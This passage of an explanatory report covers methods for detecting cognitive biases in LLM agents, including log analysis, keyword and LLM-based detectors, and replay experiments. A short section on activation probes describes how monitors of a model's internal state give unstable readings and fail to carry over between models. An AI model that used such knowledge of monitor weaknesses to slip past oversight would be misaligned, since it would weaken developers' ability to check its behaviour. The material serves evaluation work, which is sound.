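The dead-end experiment also has a ceiling effect. For eight of the nine models, the rate stayed at 100% after the neutral history. The neutral history may have had no effect on these models, or it may have delayed the change without preventing it, because the agents could make up to 12 calls and a run counted as a change if one search found the productive route. The number of searches before the change would be a more sensitive measure.

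Models may also have seen a test's questions during training. Liu and Gao point out that this would affect every version of a task alike, so it can't explain a difference between conditions. It can still hide a difference, because an agent that has memorised the right answer may be less likely to follow a misleading document. A model might also recognise a famous experiment, such as the wheel of fortune, and give the answer that psychologists consider unbiased.

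Newly written tasks, such as those in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, reduce this risk, but the wording of invented documents might reveal which side is right. To check for this, Xiao and Yu gave Haiku pairs of texts from opposing sides, without the question, and asked which one belonged to a particular unnamed group. Haiku was right 59% of the time for the document-order worlds and 53% for the dead-end worlds, both within their preset limit of 10 percentage points from chance. With real documents, a tester can instead ask the agent the questions without tools or sources, then separately analyse the ones it already knows.

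## Looking for biases in the logs of deployed agents

A developer whose agent is already in use may have a hundred thousand logged trajectories but has run no experiment. Developers already study such logs for other reasons. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites tools that diagnose failed runs, trace a failure to one agent in a group, and keep tamper-evident audit trails. Finding a bias is harder because nobody varied the cue on purpose. Search engines put better pages higher, newer documents are often more accurate, and good tools are usually right, so the cue is correlated with the merit of an option.

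### When the first option is also the best

Suppose a log contains 1,000 searches, and the agent opened the top result in 600 of them. Human raters judge that the top result was also the best one on the page in 600 searches. The observed share equals the expected share, so a binomial test detects no bias. But this log could have come from an agent that always opens the best result or from one that ignores quality and opens the top result 60% of the time.

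| Times the agent opened the top result | Top result was best (600 searches) | Another result was best (400 searches) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that follows merit | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Agent that ignores merit | 360 | 240 | 600 |

The agents differ clearly in the 400 searches where another result was better. To see this, the developer needs the results of every search rated on merit, and mistakes in the ratings can look like bias in the agent. If raters correctly judge whether the top result is best 90% of the time, they will put 420 searches in the "another result was best" column, including 60 where the top result was best. The agent that follows merit opened the top result in all 60, so it will seem to have preferred position to merit in 60 of the 420 searches, or 14%. A larger log won't reduce this error. Raters who can see the order of the results may also favour the top one.

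Automated analysis has the same problem. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an LLM agent that tests hypotheses about a collection of traces. The agent is instructed to compute statistics over all the traces, examine features in 50 to 100 of them, and repeat the comparison on two or three different samples. It then labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and can add p-values and odds ratios. Repeating a comparison on new samples is a good guard against flukes. But if the top result tends to be the best one throughout the log, the same will be true in every sample, so a confounded finding will also replicate.

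### A method for human action logs

Sinha, Asija and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs*, tried to detect anchoring and recency without ratings or an experiment. They studied marketing analysts who used a web platform to fetch and analyse data. The method relies on the principle from psychology that a bias is a consistent deviation from a norm, not a random one.

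The log covered about 1,050 users over two months. Sinha and colleagues looked at one task, dividing consumers into segments, and recorded the ten actions before and after each new segment. They then trained a neural network to predict a user's actions on one visit from the actions on the previous six. This six-visit window moves forward one visit at a time, so a user with 20 visits provides 14 windows.

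The network gives each of the six earlier visits a weight that reflects how much it contributes to the prediction. Weights learned from all users together serve as the norm, since the platform itself requires everyone to perform some actions in a certain order. Further training on one user's visits gives personal weights, and the measure of interest is

deviation = personal weight − common weight

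In an invented example, the common weights are all 0.17, and one user's weights, from the oldest visit to the newest, are 0.25, 0.21, 0.18, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. The user's deviations from the common weights fall from +0.08 to −0.08. Sinha and colleagues interpret a falling line as anchoring, because early visits have more influence than usual, and they interpret a rising line as recency. They treat a flat line as inconclusive, not as evidence that the user is unbiased.

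They tried two statistical tests on the 244 users who had between 10 and 82 visits. The simpler one doesn't use the network. It measures how much the mix of actions on each earlier visit differs from the mix on the current one, and tests whether these differences rise or fall over the window. It left 68% to 72% of users unclassified, depending on the window's length. The main test fits a line to each user's deviations across many windows, using visits held back from the earlier training. A trend counts only if its slope is significant at the 0.05 level. This requirement also checks reliability, because a trend that kept changing between windows would tend to cancel out. The main test found anchoring in 79% of users and recency in 12%, and was inconclusive for 9%.

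As a further check, Sinha and colleagues varied the window length for 97 users. The labels from four-visit and six-visit windows matched for 94% of them, while the labels from eight-visit windows matched those from either shorter window for 79%.

These checks show that the labels are fairly stable, but not that they are right. Sinha and colleagues say the main test considerably outperforms the simpler one because it classifies more users, but without known cases of bias, nobody can tell whether the extra labels are correct. The p-values are probably too small, because the regression treats neighbouring windows as independent even though they share five of their six visits. When nine experienced analysts saw graphs of the patterns, eight linked the rising line to recency but only four linked the falling line to anchoring.

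The norm is a bigger problem because it describes what users typically do, which may not be good judgement. If all users shared a bias, the norm would include it. The norm was also based partly on about 800 users outside the test group, most of whom had made nine visits or fewer. Frequent users may repeat their early actions because they have found an efficient routine, but they would look anchored when compared with occasional users.

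### Adapting the method to agents

No one seems to have published an attempt to use this method on LLM agents, and several parts of it would have to change. Many agents keep no memory between runs, so an earlier run can't influence a later one. For these agents, the windows would have to cover steps within a trajectory instead of visits. If an agent stores notes, sessions could take the place of visits.

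The first item in a trajectory is usually the user's request, which ought to influence everything that follows. An agent that kept returning to the request would be doing its job, even though the measured influence of items would fall from earlier to later ones. A tester would have to leave out the request and measure only the influence of early evidence, such as the first document the agent opened.

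Finding a norm would be harder still. A thousand runs of one model, unlike a thousand people, all share the same habits, so a norm based on them would hide any bias that the model always shows. Comparing many models on the same task would help. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks and grouped them by model, task and harness (the software around the model). Filtering and sampling at most 30 runs per group left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses, enough to describe how a typical agent behaves on many tasks.

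However, that study was designed to find traits that distinguish models, so it kept features that differ between models and stay stable across tasks. If all 80 models preferred the top result to the same degree, this filter would remove that preference. A model that differs from the other 79 may also be better than them rather than more biased. A norm for bias therefore has to include some measure of merit, which again requires ratings.

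### Agreement with a tool

Automation bias is especially hard to see in a log, because a good tool makes few errors for an agent to accept. Suppose an agent makes 400 decisions with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. An agent that checks carefully and one that never checks will both agree with the tool in the 380 cases where it is right, so only the other 20 cases can distinguish them.

If the agent follows the tool in 12 of those 20, it accepts 60% of the tool's errors, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 92 errors, or more than 1,800 decisions. The overall agreement rate is almost useless here because it would be 95% for an agent that caught every error, 98% for this one and 100% for one that caught none.

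The developer also has to find the 20 errors. Eight are easy because the agent disagreed with the tool, but the other 12 are hidden among 392 cases of agreement. Relying on user complaints would skew the sample. If users report half of the errors that reach them, the developer will learn of six errors, all of which the agent accepted, and may conclude that it accepts every error. A random sample avoids this problem, but a sample of 100 decisions would contain only about five errors.

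Even a precise rate wouldn't show whether the agent was wrong to follow the tool. The log has no answers that the agent gave without the tool, so the developer can't use it to calculate an override rate.

### Scanning for phrases and keeping scores

Some software looks for biases in an agent's written reasoning. ThoughtMCP, an open-source set of memory and reasoning tools, includes a detector for eight biases. The detector relies mainly on words and simple rules, according to the copy of its source file, *bias-pattern-recognizer.ts*, in the software directory Glama.

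The code flags the word "latest" in any step as recency bias. It flags "already" as the sunk cost fallacy unless some step mentions the future, prospects or expected value. It flags the letters "fits" as stereotyping, even inside words such as "profits" and "benefits". A research agent that wrote "I have already checked the latest filing on profits" would get three flags for one harmless sentence.

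The rule for anchoring compares the first number in an early estimate with the first number in the conclusion, and flags a difference of less than 10%. It therefore flags agents whose first estimate was accurate. The code also reads only the digits before a decimal point or comma. If an agent first estimates revenue at $4.1 billion and then concludes that it was $4.9 billion, the detector reads 4 both times and reports insufficient adjustment.

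The detector will miss biases that don't show in the agent's wording. For example, it won't flag an agent that opens the top result in every search and writes only that it is opening a relevant source.

According to a comment in ThoughtMCP's code, its detector finds over 70% of biases with under 15% false positives. The project's documentation, Glama's *ThoughtMCP Cognitive Architecture v0.5.0*, lists 3,457 software tests and states that all accuracy targets are met. It doesn't describe any labelled traces, who labelled them or how common each bias was, so the figures are unverified.

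Even if the detector flags 70% of biased traces and only 15% of unbiased ones, as claimed, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 traces are biased. The detector flags 35 of these and about 143 of the 950 unbiased traces, so about four in five of its flags are false. This share depends heavily on how common the bias is.

| Biased traces per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
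|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 143 | 80% |
| 200 | 140 | 120 | 46% |
| 500 | 350 | 75 | 18% |

A detector this accurate would still be useful for choosing which traces to read. In the first row, reading 178 flagged traces would turn up 35 of the 50 biased ones, whereas reading 178 random traces would turn up about nine. It would be much less useful for estimating how common the bias is. In principle, one can correct the flag rate for the detector's errors:

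estimated share biased = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If 17.75% of traces are flagged, the estimate is (0.1775 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15) = 5%, which is correct. But if the developer wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 17%, the estimate would fall to 1.4%.

It is also unclear what the 15% refers to. If each of the eight checks wrongly flags 15% of unbiased traces and their errors are independent, then 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%, of unbiased traces will get at least one flag. Another part of the project's code, Glama's *bias learning system*, defines "false positive rate" as the share of flags that users mark as wrong. In the example with 50 biased traces, that would be 80%, not 15%. When this rate exceeds 30% for a type of bias, the code reduces that type's weight by a fifth. This is sensible, but it depends on users recognising false flags.

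The second example, lex-bias, is a small Ruby package that works from numbers instead of phrases. According to Ruby Toolbox's *lex-bias* page, it checks for anchoring, confirmation bias, availability, recency and sunk cost before an agent makes a decision. The developer supplies the inputs, such as recent events, the amount already invested and the expected return. The package keeps a running score of the agent's susceptibility to each bias, using an exponential moving average that gives recent checks more weight.

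In the documentation's example, an investment of 500,000 and an expected return of 0.1 produce a sunk cost flag with a magnitude of 0.7. But the agent hasn't yet decided whether to continue, so the flag marks a situation where people often make this mistake, not a mistake by the agent. Similarly, the package checks for confirmation bias when the evidence points the same way as the hypothesis, which also happens when the hypothesis is correct.

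A running score can't correct such errors, because averaging reduces noise but not a consistent mistake. If each check were scored 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, an unbiased agent that was wrongly flagged in 15% of checks would settle at a susceptibility of about 0.15. Ruby Toolbox's page gives no accuracy figure for the package and lists the project as archived. The page for the only listed version, Esity's *lex-bias 0.1.0* (2026), shows 62 downloads, so few developers are likely to rely on it.

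### LLMs as detectors

An LLM can tell "profits" from "fits", which a simple substring search can confuse. Xie and colleagues built a multi-agent detector that starts with two screening agents, one told to be aggressive and the other conservative, which list the biases a text might contain. A separate agent then argues for each candidate bias, using a description retrieved from a library of 72. These agents debate in a knockout tournament, where two referees score each debate on criteria such as evidence and consistency, and a trained decision module combines their scores.

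Its accuracy is 70%, about twice GPT-4's, with 64% on the biased samples and 72% on the unbiased ones. It therefore wrongly flags 28% of unbiased samples, almost twice the false-alarm rate claimed for ThoughtMCP. If 50 of 1,000 traces were biased, the system would correctly flag about 32 of them and wrongly flag about 270 others, so about nine in ten flags would be false.

The reported accuracies imply that about 27% of the samples contained a bias, so a program that always answered "no bias" would have been right about 73% of the time, which makes the overall accuracy less impressive. Such a program would have found no biases, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for a detector of something uncommon. The samples were single answers to questions written to elicit particular biases, and a long trajectory could be harder to judge.

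Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues tested detectors on prompts instead of behaviour. They took yes-or-no questions and added a sentence that suggested a wrong answer. The sentence gave the user's opinion (acquiescence bias), cited a recent news article (availability bias) or stated that everyone else agreed (the bandwagon effect). Three models then had to identify the bias using a collection of articles about cognitive biases.

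The best model, QwQ, had an F1 score of 1.00 for the bandwagon effect, 0.91 for availability and 0.12 for acquiescence. F1 combines the share of cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. All prompts of one type used the same added sentence, so QwQ may have achieved a perfect score just by recognising that sentence. For acquiescence, it usually classified the user's opinion as unbiased, an understandable error because people often mention what they think when they ask a question.

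Three-quarters of these prompts contained a bias, so the scores would probably be lower on ordinary logs, where many more unbiased prompts could trigger false alarms. The bias in a prompt also may not affect the model's answer. A detector like this is therefore better suited to finding logged tasks that contain a cue than to identifying biased answers. The developer can then rerun those tasks without the cue.

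Anyone with access to a model's internal activations can look for bias there instead of in the text. *CogBias* trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from these activations whether the model is in a biased state, and applied them to every token as the model wrote. It reports AUC, the probability that a probe scores a biased example higher than an unbiased one, where 0.5 is chance. For information-processing biases in Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC was 0.979. For response biases, which include the preference for the first answer, it was 0.859 in Qwen2.5-72B but 0.522 in Llama.

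A probe that works on one model may therefore fail on another, even for the same family of bias. The estimates can also be unstable. In Qwen, the estimated probability of bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.99 within single answers, so whether a monitor with a fixed threshold raised an alarm could depend on which tokens it read. Probes also need activations, which ordinary logs don't contain and developers generally can't record when they use a closed model through its API.

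### Randomising and replaying

A better solution is to make the cue independent of merit, which the developer can do in the running system by randomly changing the order of options in a small share of tasks. For example, the software might pick 10% of searches at random, swap the top two results in a random half of them, and record which ones it swapped. Within that 10%, each of the two pages appears first in half the searches and second in the other half, regardless of its merit. Any difference in how often the agent opens a page when it appears first rather than second is therefore due to position.

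Randomising gives some users a slightly worse order. This matters little for interchangeable tools or neighbouring search results, but nobody should randomly relabel a false medical claim as verified in a system that patients use. Replay is safer in such cases. The developer takes a logged task, restores the context as it was just before the decision, changes only the cue and lets the model choose again. Xiao and Yu's experiment with inserted dead-end searches was similar, except that its histories were written for the test.

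Every replay with a changed input needs an unchanged replay for comparison. Suppose the developer replays 200 decisions in which the agent opened the top result. The agent opens the same document in 180 replays with the original order and in 120 with the top two results swapped, so the effect of position is 30 percentage points. Comparing the swapped replays with the log would give 40 points, because the agent opened that document in all 200 logged decisions. The extra 10 points are regression to the mean, since the developer chose these decisions because the agent had opened the top result.

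Replay also gets much more information from the tool decisions, because the developer can replace the tool's answer with a wrong one in all 400 cases. If the agent accepts 60% of these wrong answers, the interval is about 55% to 65%, compared with 39% to 78% from the 20 natural errors. Replaying the tasks without the tool shows which ones the agent can answer alone, and so gives the override rate. But the inserted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because an agent may catch an absurd answer and accept a plausible one.

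A replay is most reliable for the agent's next decision. Once the agent takes an action that it didn't take in the original run, the log doesn't contain the result. The developer then has to stop, simulate the result or call the real tool. Real tools may return different data, and some have side effects, such as sending an email or placing an order. To find out whether the bias affects the final answer, a developer will usually need an isolated copy of the environment.

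The model may also have changed since the log was made, as DeepSeek's did during Blankenstein and colleagues' experiment. This is another reason to alternate altered and unaltered replays and compare them with each other, rather than comparing the altered replays with the log.

A developer can notice model updates by replaying the same saved decisions every week. With 200 decisions, a rise from 60% to 70% is about twice the standard error if the two weeks are treated as separate samples, so a smaller change could easily go unnoticed. Comparing each decision with its own result from the other week makes the check more sensitive. A change in the results may also come from an edit to the system prompt or the search tool, so the log should record the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools, along with the model's settings and everything the tools returned.
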